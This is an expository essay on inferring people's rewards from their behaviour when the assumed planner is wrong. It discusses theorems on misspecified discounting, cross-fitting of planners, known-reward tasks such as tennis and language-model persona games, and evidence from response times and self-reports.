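Two rewards can be called equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this strict definition, an analyst who assumes a softmax planner still recovers an equivalent reward if the assumed precision is wrong, but not if the planner is wrong in any other way. Under a weaker definition, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same best policies. An analyst can then assume a softmax planner that values each action as though the person will choose optimally afterwards, and still recover an equivalent reward as long as the person takes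 every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. An analyst who assumes that people always choose optimally has no such robustness under either definition.

A person who discounts more than the analyst assumes may not take the best action most often. Suppose the person discounts by half and values the later good at 1.5. They take it only 43.8% of the time, and the analyst, who assumes no discounting, infers a value of 0.75 and so gets even the order of the two original goods wrong.

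Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can make the recovered reward very wrong. Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they are opposites. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the recovered reward and the person's, which they regard as very large. The result covers all the standard planners, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

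The reason is the freedom in the reward that Cao and colleagues described. Adding V(s) − γE[V(s′)] to a reward does not change the choices of a planner with discount factor γ, whatever V is. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.9 and the person's discount factor is 0.89. The added term can be split in two:

V(s) − 0.9·E[V(s′)] = (V(s) − 0.89·E[V(s′)]) − 0.01·E[V(s′)]

Only the part outside the brackets makes a difference to someone who discounts at 0.89, and it has no upper limit because V has none. In the bridge example, a reward of 1,000 for arriving early and −900.13 for crossing the bridge fits the driver's 88% exactly if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.89, the same rewards make the long road better by 8 units.

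Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong assumptions about the outcomes people expect from their actions, if the reward can depend on the outcome. Suppose the analyst thinks the driver expects to skid on 10% of icy crossings. A reward of 90 for skidding and −10 for not skidding then averages zero, so adding it to the fitted reward changes none of the predicted choices. If the driver actually expects to skid on 11% of crossings, the added reward averages 1, or 100 if the two values are 9,000 and −1,000.

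These theorems allow every possible reward, including absurd ones, and an analyst who can rule those out may get much closer to the true reward. In the now-or-later example, if we fix the value of the first good at 1, the fitted value of the later good is 1.5/γ, where γ is the assumed discount factor. If the person's discount factor is 0.5 and we assume 0.55, we get 2.73 instead of 3.

### When a planner is almost right

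The assumed planner might be slightly wrong in a way nobody has identified. Skalse and Abate consider planners that produce nearly the same policy as the assumed one for every reward. They prove that the assumed planner is robust to all such small changes only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different policies. No continuous planner meets this condition. For example, a softmax chooser with a precision of 1 who values one good 0.01 more than another takes the better one 50.25% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

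The proof relies on rewards close to zero, as in this example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that people are unlikely to have such rewards and suggest considering only rewards above some minimum size. Stronger preferences are less fragile. If the person in the now-or-later example took the later good 61.2% of the time instead of 62.2%, the patient analyst's estimate would fall only from 1.5 to 1.46.

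In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, but they also proved a worst-case result for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any set of observed actions, they construct a planner for the person that is as close to the assumed one as we like but still makes the inferred reward badly wrong. In their example, actions and the reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and people with a high parameter prefer high actions. The analyst sees a single action of 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But the person's parameter is near 0, and they chose 1 because they overrate a tiny range of actions around it.

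The constructed person has a quirk at exactly the actions that the analyst happened to observe. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and prove that the error stays small on average under two conditions. First, a single reward must fit the person's behaviour best. Second, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least c, under both planners. The average squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

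(2/c)·D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the assumed planner predicts the person's actions when given the true reward.

We can apply this bound to the now-or-later example, where the person has a discount factor of 0.5 and values the later good at 3. If we know that the value lies between 1 and 3, c is about 0.059. For an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.55, D is 0.0026, so the error can be at most 0.30. The actual error is 0.27. For the patient analyst, D is 0.22 and the bound is 2.7, which is too large to be informative because the whole range is only 2 wide. The actual error is 1.5.

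Hong and colleagues also show that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ mainly because of the first condition. If only one reward fits, the analyst cannot add an arbitrary V, which rules out the absurd rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this condition fails in most real cases, that the second condition is hard to interpret, and that rewards with similar numbers can lead to very different behaviour. Hong and colleagues themselves give a counterexample to the second condition, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best only when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6.

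Their experiments fit the hopeful view: in both settings they tested, the error in the reward grew more slowly than in proportion to D. The first setting was a set of three grid worlds, where simulated people could either go past lava to a goal of unknown value or stop at a waypoint worth 1. Some underestimated their chance of slipping, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. The second was Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the unknown parameter was the pad's position.

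The researchers also collected landing attempts from ten real people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching a pad off to one side. They trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually mixed it into an assumed planner that started out nearly optimal. As the program's share grew, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, and the assumed planner improved by moving directly towards a copy of the players. An analyst who does not know how people deviate from the assumed planner cannot improve it this way.

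### Simulating with one planner and fitting with another

If nothing is known about the planner, no assistant can guarantee less than half the maximal regret, but an analyst usually has a few candidates in mind. *Cross-fitting* shows how much the recovered reward depends on which candidate is assumed. The analyst simulates behaviour with one candidate, fits the reward with another, and compares the result with the reward used in the simulation. Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar test with drivers who ignored ice, but supplied the true reward.

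The table below shows the results of cross-fitting two planners from the now-or-later example. The simulated person always values the later good at 3, and there is enough data that random error is negligible. An assistant must then choose between the later good and an alternative whose value it knows.

| Person's planner | Assumed planner | Fitted value | Loss if the alternative is worth 2 | Loss if the alternative is worth 4 |
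|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient | Discounting | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounting | Patient | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounting | Discounting | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary recovery check covers only the first and last rows, where the two planners match and nothing is lost. The middle rows show that neither assumption is safer in general. An analyst who wrongly assumes patience gives up the later good too easily, while one who wrongly assumes discounting holds on to it too long.

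Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, cross-fitted a larger set of planners. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. The analyst saw up to 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each of 64 possible rewards. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability the analyst gave the true reward, so lower was better. An analyst who ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 rewards as equally likely would score 4.16.

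An analyst who assumed a softmax planner with a precision of 10 could score worse than someone who never looked at the behaviour. One of the grid worlds shows how this can happen. A short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The softmax analyst assumes that the person did notice it, and concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

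However, analysts who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than those who assumed softmax. So did analysts who confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting of future rewards and a fixed limit on the number of steps considered. Knowing roughly how people go wrong may therefore be enough to avoid the worst errors.

Chan and colleagues also measured how well an analyst who knows a simulated driver's planner can infer the driver's reward from their behaviour. Guessing among the four possible rewards would score 1.39, and lower scores are better. The analyst scored 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead but 1.38 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, because the seven-step drivers merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward. A recovery check would therefore favour the three-step planner, whichever planner real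 drivers had.

Like model recovery, cross-fitting cannot show which planner is right. If all the candidate planners lead to similar rewards, choosing between them matters little, but the person's real planner may not be among them. If the rewards differ, the analyst can at least work out how confident they need to be before acting.

Suppose the real person takes the later good 62.2% of the time, and the analyst thinks they are either patient, so that the good is worth 1.5, or discount by half, so that it is worth 3. An assistant should replace the good with an alternative worth 2 only if the probability that the person is patient exceeds two-thirds. At a probability of 0.4, the assistant should keep the later good, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.4. Learning whether the person is patient before deciding would raise the expected value to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, so evidence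 that settled the question would be worth 0.2 per decision.

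## Evidence from tasks where the reward is known

In the now-or-later example, the assistant needed to know whether the person was patient or discounted by half. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that choices alone cannot settle this, so the analyst needs other information about the person. This can come from a *known-reward task*, in which the experimenter has independent grounds for saying what the person is trying to achieve, for example because the rules of a game define winning.

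Suppose the good available now is still worth 1, and the experimenter knows that a particular later good is worth 2. The log-odds of choosing the later good are then 2 − 1 = 1 for the patient planner, 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0 for the discounter, and −2 + 1 = −1 for the negated patient planner. Each planner gives a definite prediction because the reward is known and the analyst cannot adjust it to improve the fit.

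| Planner | Takes a later good worth 2 | Takes a later good worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Discounting by half | 50% | 73.1% |
| Negated patient | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| Choosing at random | 50% | 50% |

If the person takes the later good worth 2 on 50 of 100 occasions, that result is about 160,000 times more likely under the discounter than under the patient planner, whereas a successful recovery check favoured neither. The result is equally strong evidence against the negated patient planner. That planner had matched the patient planner in every earlier test because it was always paired with the opposite reward, but when both have the same reward, they predict opposite preferences.

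Choices at one payoff are seldom enough to identify discounting. Someone who chose at random would also take the later good half the time, and only choices at the larger payoff would distinguish that person from the discounter. Different combinations of precision (β) and discounting (γ) can also predict the same choices at one payoff. The log-odds of choosing a later good worth 2 are β(2γ − 1), which is 0.5 both when β is 1 and γ is 0.75 and when β is 0.5 and γ is 1. For a later good worth 4, the first pair predicts that it will be chosen 88% of the time and the second predicts 82%.

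Once the analyst has established that the person discounts by half, the analyst can infer that the original good is worth 3 from the fact that the person took it 62.2% of the time. This inference assumes that the person plans the same way about both goods.

### Learning how simulated people plan

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tried this two-step method on simulated people moving around a small grid. Its motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month in advance, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An analyst who treats mistakes as random noise cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If we had watched the same student on assignments we knew they wanted to hand in on time, we could have seen whether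 they tend to underestimate or overestimate the work.

The simulated people had systematic biases of this kind. Some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, some misjudged how likely they were to slip, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards until it turned rewards into actions much as the simulated person did. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the reward that would make it reproduce that person's behaviour in a new task.

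Another version of the method does not use known rewards. It assumes that the person is close to optimal and pushes the network towards optimal planning. That assumption rules out the negated planner. With known rewards, the analyst can instead observe that the person mostly gets what they want, at least in those tasks. Observing this seems better to me than assuming it, but it takes more work, because somebody has to find tasks whose rewards are known.

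A learned planner gave better estimates of the reward than a wrong assumption about the planner. But the network planned inaccurately, and its errors worsened the estimates far more than learning the biases improved them. An exact planner with slightly wrong assumptions did better, even when the network had known rewards to learn from. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, analysts would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

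### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* later avoided the inaccurate planner by not learning one. It trained a program to predict rewards from new behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. On the grid tasks that Shah and colleagues had used, the program came close to the best possible score for all six kinds of simulated person, and matched or beat their known-reward method in every condition.

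The same approach worked with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. In one test, the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Programs that imitated the demonstrations made no progress. Other demonstrators reached for a point displaced from the goal, or in the extreme case for the goal's mirror image. This behaviour resembles the negated planner's, and a program can learn to reverse it if the training examples include the true goals.

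All these demonstrators were simulated, and the method needs a lot of labelled data. When the arm circled around a wrong position, the robot closed 78% of the distance in the pick-up task after training on 1,280 tasks, but only 50% after training on 80. Each task had 10,000 labelled states. For reaching a goal, the figures were 93% and 81%. Several earlier studies cited in the paper did observe people in tasks with known rewards, but used the observations to estimate a few features of the planner, such as its precision or the person's beliefs about what their actions would do.

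*Supervised Reward Inference* also proves that, with enough data and a flexible enough program, the inferred reward approaches the average of the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. The proof assumes that behaviour and rewards follow the same distribution in training and in use. If everyone in the training data discounts by half, the program learns that a rate of 62.2% means a value of 3, and it will also return 3 for a patient person with that rate. If that rate came equally often from discounters who valued the good at 3 and patient people who valued it at 1.5, the program would return 2.25, which is wrong for both. The analyst no longer has to write down a planner, but still has to assume that the people in the training data plan like the person of interest.

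### Beliefs and foresight in tennis

The rules of a sport can supply a known reward for real people. Rawat and Rust give the example of *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional tennis. One player serves throughout a service game, which goes to the first player with at least four points and a lead of two. The researchers set the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They observed whether each serve went to the receiver's left, right or body, and inferred how far ahead the server planned and what the server believed about the chances of each serve.

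Knowing the reward was not enough to determine these beliefs. The score and the directions of the two previous first serves define 324 situations, and an unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues instead used formulas with 44 parameters. Rawat and Rust likewise say that the beliefs can be identified because the reward is known and the restrictions on beliefs are reasonable.

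The study compared three planners: one maximised the chance of winning the whole game, one the current point and one the current serve. It tested them on ten pairings of top players, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The point planner scored best in four pairings, the serve planner in three and the game planner in one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves with no planner scored better than all three.

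The game planner usually did badly because it could fit the serves only by assuming that the server was too pessimistic. For Nadal serving to Federer, the fitted beliefs implied that Nadal would win 64% of his service games, but he actually won 79%. An analyst free to change the reward could have explained the same serves without assuming such pessimism.

The comparison still assumes that the players' beliefs were roughly accurate. The researchers fitted the same probabilities to the players' choices and to the results of the points, so a planning model scored badly if it could fit the choices only with probabilities far from those results. A server who planned the whole game but was pessimistic could therefore look short-sighted.

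Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main problem was wrong beliefs, not an inability to optimise. They estimate that the best serving strategy would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, if Djokovic did not adapt. By contrast, Gauriot, Page and Wooders studied nearly 500,000 serves, and their results supported the earlier finding that servers win equally often in each direction, as they should if neither player can gain by changing strategy. Anderson and colleagues think their result differs largely because they took previous serves into account. When they left those out, they could reject the hypothesis that the server was equally likely to win the point in each direction for only two of the ten pairings.

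### Language models told what to value

A researcher can tell a language model what to value and then see whether a method recovers those values from its choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) with three models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They wrote 24 personas, which are instructions describing what the model should care about, such as only the environment or only equality.

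Each model played three games for one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew. In the public goods game, contributing tokens lowered the contributor's own earnings but usually raised the players' total earnings. In the collective-risk dilemma, the players had to contribute enough together to avoid a possible loss. In the common-pool resource dilemma, they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. Choices in all three games could also raise or lower an environmental score, which earned the players nothing.

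The researchers described the value of an outcome, apart from a constant scale, as

θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a·Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env·E

X is the model's own earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the environmental score. θ_m is the weight on money, θ_a is the share of that weight given to the partner, and θ_env is the weight on the environment. A positive θ_eq penalises inequality and a negative one rewards it. The absolute values of θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env sum to 1. The planner had five adjustable features: its discount factor, its softmax precision, how often it looked only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat the previous action, and how often it chose at random.

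Abels and colleagues estimated the weights and the planner together. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because they allowed only one family of planners and one formula for the reward. They acknowledge that joint estimation does not prove there is only one way to separate preferences from decision-making.

The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. The match was clearest for extreme instructions. The average estimate of θ_eq was 0.98 for the persona that cared only about equality and −0.99 for the one that cared only about inequality. A negated planner would have reversed these signs, so the result is evidence against negation if the models adopted the values they were given. Smaller differences were harder to detect. Intended money weights of one-third and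 one-half gave average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a recovery check on simulated players. The persona comparison tests more than such a check would, because the assumed planner generates a simulated player's choices but not a language model's. Close agreement between intended and estimated weights is therefore some evidence that the assumed planner is adequate.

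A mismatch is harder to interpret. For the persona that cared only about the environment, the average estimate of θ_env was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. In the common-pool dilemma, the models may not have followed the instruction, the assumed planner may have been wrong, or the choices may have contained too little information about the weight. A recovery check could test the last explanation. If estimates for simulated players with a weight of 1 also averaged about 0.42, the design of the game or the fitting would explain the low estimate.

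The researchers also gave the models ten established tests of preferences and five of their own. In some, the model divided money between itself and a passive recipient. Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own and the recipient's earnings in these tests, but gave almost none to their partner's earnings in the games. Predictions based on the tests underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves, even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. A difference in foresight therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The models may have valued different things in the two settings, or turned the same values into choices differently.

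### Do people want what the task pays?

Experimental economists depend on a similar assumption whenever they pay participants. Vernon Smith's theory of *induced value*, from the 1970s and early 1980s, describes when payment can give people preferences that the experimenter knows. Participants must always want more of the payment, and they must understand how their choices determine the amount. The payment must also outweigh anything else they care about, such as effort or boredom. Smith added that participants should know only their own payoffs, so that envy or generosity does not affect their choices.

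An experimenter can do much to meet these conditions, and can test for some failures by varying the payoff. Suppose a patient person finds waiting unpleasant enough to take 1 off the value of the later good. With a payoff of 2, the log-odds of choosing the later good are 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for the discounter. With a payoff of 4, the patient person takes the later good 88.1% of the time and the discounter takes it 73.1% of the time.

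Other failures are harder to detect. A patient person who values the later good at half what the experimenter thinks will make the same choices as the discounter at every payoff. Adding a second step of delay, as in the earlier test, distinguishes the two if the good keeps its value to the patient person, but not if its value halves again. The experimenter then has to decide whether caring less about later goods is part of what the person wants or a mistake in pursuing it. This is a *normative assumption*, which no observation of behaviour can supply.

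A tennis server may have goals beyond winning the current game. *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026) treats tennis as a problem of deciding at which scores to use limited effort and focus. A player who saves energy for a more important game is still trying to win the match, but a model that counts only the current game may treat this as an error. A server may also accept a slightly worse serve now to remain unpredictable later.

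Telling a language model what reward to pursue does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. Abels and colleagues predicted new choices better when they let the reward weights depart from the intended values than when they fixed the weights and refitted only the planner. This could be because the models departed from their instructions, or because the assumed planner was flawed and the freer weights helped compensate for the flaw.

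### Does the same planner operate elsewhere?

Even if the experimenter is right about the reward, the person may plan differently in the task of interest. Shah and colleagues make what they call a strong assumption, that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They think this is reasonable for variations of one task, but they expect biases to differ between tasks because people may use rules of thumb suited to each one. For example, a tennis player who thinks only about the current point may plan years ahead when saving for retirement.

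The analyst can test this assumption with a second task where the reward is known, by estimating the planner in one task, keeping it fixed, and predicting behaviour in the other. For example, a person who discounts money by half could be offered a meal that arrives one step later and is known to be worth 4 to them on arrival. If they discount meals the same way, they should take it 73.1% of the time. A rate of 95% would suggest that they are patient about meals, unless the analyst was wrong about the meal's value.

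Abels and colleagues also fitted their model in one game and used it to predict choices in another. In most cases it predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as a nearly perfect planner with the intended preferences. It did somewhat worse for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when they transferred the model from that dilemma to the public goods game. These results are encouraging, but they transferred the estimated preferences along with the planner. To test the planner alone, they could have kept the intended preferences, transferred only the planner's five features, and compared the predictions with those of a planner refitted in the new game.

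More tests of this kind would increase confidence in the assumption, especially if the tasks became steadily more like the one of interest. Suppose a planner estimated in one task predicts behaviour well in ten others. If we began with no idea how often planners carry over, and the next task were drawn at random from the same pool, the probability of another success would be 11/12, or about 92%. But the pool contains only tasks whose rewards we know, so it excludes the task of interest. Tasks with known rewards tend to be short, with clear rules and payoffs, and people may plan differently when they have to work out what they want as they go along.

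Two planners can also behave identically in every known-reward task and differ only in the task of interest. For example, the planner that overrates the bridge by 12 units behaves normally wherever there is no bridge. An experimenter could add a bridge to a driving simulation and pay drivers only for arriving early. But if a driver kept taking the bridge when it was slower, the experimenter would still have to decide whether the driver overrated the bridge or liked it enough to give up the money.

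## Evidence from decision processes and from people's own judgements

When more choices cannot show whether a driver overrates a bridge or simply likes it, an experimenter can study how the driver decides, or ask the driver.

### Two programs for one poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of Texas hold'em to show what evidence about how a person reaches a decision can add. In this form of poker, players combine two private cards with five shared ones. Alice has two kings, and the shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so she has a full house. Bob could have any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them, the other two tens, would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice must fold or call, and the winner then takes the money.

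Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will almost certainly win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, thinks winning big would flatter him, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either, given the beliefs that accompany it.

Suppose that Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version calculates her chance of winning from the cards, which comes to 99.9%, and calls if the chance is above 50%. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour, at perhaps 20%, and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions call, but the first is playing to win and the second to lose. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out inferring these goals from the code, because it covers only what can be learned from the policy.

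The inference works only if we interpret the variables correctly. In the second version, we know only that one variable falls when Bob looks confident. We took it to be Alice's chance of winning, but *Figuring out what Alice wants part II* points out that Alice may regard Bob as a bluffer. In that case, a low value means that Bob probably has a weak hand, and calling when the value is low is consistent with wanting to win money after all.

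We could learn more about the number by watching how it changes. Suppose Bob behaves in a certain way and turns out to have a strong hand. If the number is then lower when he behaves that way again, and higher when Alice's own cards are better, it is probably an estimate of her chance of winning. Armstrong suggests that brain scans could similarly help with people by showing how the brain handles particular concepts. In a later discussion, he concedes that this is mostly science fiction for now.

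*Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts that we could learn what a human Alice wants by watching her in other situations, such as when Bob flirts with her, when she talks to her friends, or when she glimpses his cards. But this works only because we already assume a great deal about how people in love behave. Without those assumptions, Alice could want Bob and still do everything that someone who loves money would do.

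### Changing one thing at a time

Psychologists cannot directly observe the process behind a person's decision, so they fit models whose parameters stand for different parts of it. They can test such a model for *selective influence* by varying something, such as time pressure, that should affect only one part of the decision, and checking whether only the matching parameter changes.

In the now-or-later example, the analyst who assumed patience had to halve the good's fitted value to explain the discounter's choices when the delay increased to two steps. If the good is durable, a longer delay should not change what it is worth on arrival, so the halving is evidence against the assumption of patience. A recovery check could not have produced this evidence, because a simulated patient person's values change only when the analyst changes them.

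Response times make more of these tests possible. In the *drift diffusion model*, a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option over the other until the total reaches a boundary, and then chooses. Let v be the drift, the average speed at which evidence builds up, and let the boundaries lie at a distance a on either side of the starting point. With a standard amount of noise,

P(later good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

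mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the drift equals the difference in value, the first formula is softmax choice with a precision of 2a. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, note that an analyst who ignores response times is left with exactly this softmax model.

Suppose one person has a drift of 0.5 and boundaries at 0.5, while another has a drift of 0.25 and boundaries at 1. Both choose the later good 62.2% of the time, so we cannot tell from their choices alone that the first has a stronger preference and the second is more cautious. We can tell them apart by their response times, because the second takes four times as long on average (0.98 units of time, compared with 0.24).

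Time pressure should bring the boundaries closer together without changing the drift. If the first person's boundaries move to 0.25, the rate of choosing the later good drops to 56.2% and the mean decision time to 0.06. An analyst who looked only at choices and kept the precision fixed would conclude that the later good's value had fallen from 1.5 to 1.25 under the patient planner. An analyst who also had the decision times could see that the person had become less cautious but wanted the good as much as before.

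### A blinded test

*The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether experts can make such inferences from real behaviour. Twenty students judged whether clouds of moving dots were drifting left or right. The experimenters varied the difficulty by having 20% or 10% of the dots move together. They varied caution by telling the students to be fast or accurate, and bias by sometimes making one direction twice as common as the other.

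They built 14 datasets from the results. Each contained two conditions that differed in difficulty, caution, bias or some combination of these, or did not differ at all. Seventeen teams of modellers, each using a different procedure, judged how the conditions differed in difficulty, caution, bias and *non-decision time*, the time a person needs to take in the dots and press the button. Each team made 56 judgements without knowing what had changed.

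The teams were right 71% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 62% to 84%. This average is less impressive than it looks, because "no difference" was the correct answer to 29 of the 56 questions, and a team that always gave that answer would have scored 52%. Still, real people produced the data, so the teams' successes are evidence that the parameters track something in people.

The errors differed between models. When only the instruction about speed had changed, teams using the diffusion model tended to report a change in non-decision time as well as caution. Teams using a rival model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately, tended to report a change in ease. The models may fail to separate changes in caution from changes in non-decision time or ease. Or the instruction may change more than caution, since people told to be accurate may try harder or check that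 they are about to press the right button.

Dutilh and colleagues rescored the answers on the assumption that the instruction also affects non-decision time. The simpler diffusion model's average score rose from 74% to 83%, and its rival's fell from 66% to 56%. So experimenters must know how the instruction affects people before they can tell which model is valid, and part of the evidence for that effect comes from fitting the models.

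The dots have the further advantage that an experimenter can set exactly how many of them move together, whereas nobody can set how much a person wants a meal.

### Response times, gaze and brain damage

Echenique and colleagues applied their method to an existing experiment on choices between sooner and later rewards. They fitted the model to 100 of each participant's choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times improved the predictions and raised the estimated discount factors, so people appeared more patient. The researchers consider these estimates more credible because the model that produced them predicts better.

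Better predictions are a good reason to prefer one drift diffusion model to another, but they do not show that the model has divided the drift correctly between values and discounting. In the now-or-later example, the drift towards the later good is γw − 1. This is 0.5 both for the patient person who values the good at 1.5 and for the discounter who values it at 3, so the two would choose equally often and equally fast. The negated patient planner would also match them.

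*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system that sees only which of two answers people prefer cannot adapt correctly to every new kind of person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. But the proof assumes a drift diffusion process with the same boundaries for everyone. If we assume boundaries at 0.5 for a person whose boundaries are at 1, and estimate the drift from the ratio of average choice to average time, we get half the true drift. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) cites evidence that response times make parameter estimates more reliable, but estimates can be reliable even when the model is wrong.

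Decision times can also check a planner that was fitted without them. *Approximate planning in spatial search* compared people's decision times as they searched mazes with their fitted temperatures, which were lower for people whose searches came closer to the best plan. The predicted time for an initial decision was 3,515 milliseconds at a temperature of zero, and fell by 255 milliseconds for each unit of temperature. For subsequent decisions, it was 905 milliseconds at zero and rose by 55 milliseconds per unit. People who searched well therefore took longer over initial decisions and less time over later ones, as we would expect if they were planning ahead.

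However, the reported statistics imply that temperature accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in initial times. A difference in what people want could also produce the same result, because a person who cared more about doing well might both think longer and search better.

Evidence about where people look bears more directly on the icy bridge. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) re-analyses experiments in which people planned a path through a small grid. In two of them, objects in the grid stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could compare the share of people who uncovered each object with the probability, under each of two models, that the object enters a person's simplified picture of the grid. One model has the same form as Banerjee and colleagues' model of drivers, but without the biases.

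Suppose we hid the ice in the same way. If drivers uncovered it and still crossed as often as on dry mornings, we could hardly claim they had overlooked it. If they never uncovered it, we would learn less, because what people attend to depends partly on what they want, and a driver who doesn't mind skidding has no reason to look for ice. Eye movements are also ambiguous. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots*, a study of people steering robots, reports that a mental event can cause a particular fixation, but that one can't tell from the fixation which event caused it.

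Studying people with brain damage is another way to separate planning from wanting. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025) compared ten patients who had damage to a region behind the forehead that seems to matter for planning with eight patients who had damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. Each person played 40 games of four-in-a-row against a computer, on a board with four rows and nine columns.

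The researchers fitted a model that separates how many moves ahead a player looks, how well they judge a position, and how often they overlook a feature of the board. The ten patients played worse than both other groups, and the model estimated that they looked fewer moves ahead and overlooked more features. The game is a known-reward task, but foresight is inferred from the players' moves rather than measured in the brain, and patients who cared less about winning might also look fewer moves ahead.

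### Asking people about their mistakes

A driver who says "I never saw the ice" tells us something that watching a thousand crossings did not. But Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that speaking is also behaviour, so the no-free-lunch theorem covers it too. One simple explanation of everything people say is that they are fully rational and speak for effect, as a dishonest politician does. To use the driver's statement as evidence, we have to assume that the driver is trying to tell the truth and is able to.

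If we do assume this, people's judgements can add a lot of evidence. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since both should reflect the same wants but may have different biases. For example, people seem to discount the future more when they act than when they say what they prefer.

Suppose the person in the now-or-later example takes the later good 62.2% of the time, but on reflection approves of taking it 88.1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 for choices and 2 for approvals. If approval involves no discounting and has the same precision as choice, then w − 1 = 2, so the later good is worth 3. The choices then give 3γ − 1 = 0.5, so γ is 0.5. Under these assumptions, the choices and approvals together determine both the value and the discount factor.

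But approval may also be biased. If the person is patient, values the good at 1.5 and gives the prudent answer a bonus of 1.5 because they like to sound prudent, the result is the same 88.1%. The commenter accepts that an analyst would still need some outside information about what counts as a bias, but hopes the analyst would need less of it.

People's judgements of their own mistakes are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Someone might call their impatience a mistake after a question about pensions, and defend it after a question about enjoying life. The later good is worth 3 on the first answer and 1.5 on the second. We could record and even predict both answers without learning which one an assistant should act on. We have the same problem when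 someone changes their mind after hearing an argument, because they may have seen an error or may just have been swayed by a persuasive speaker.

### How economists identify mistakes

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed an approach that relies on choices as far as possible. Option A counts as better for a person than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. This rule is cautious and often leaves options unranked. In the now-or-later example, the person sometimes chooses one good and sometimes the other, so neither counts as better.

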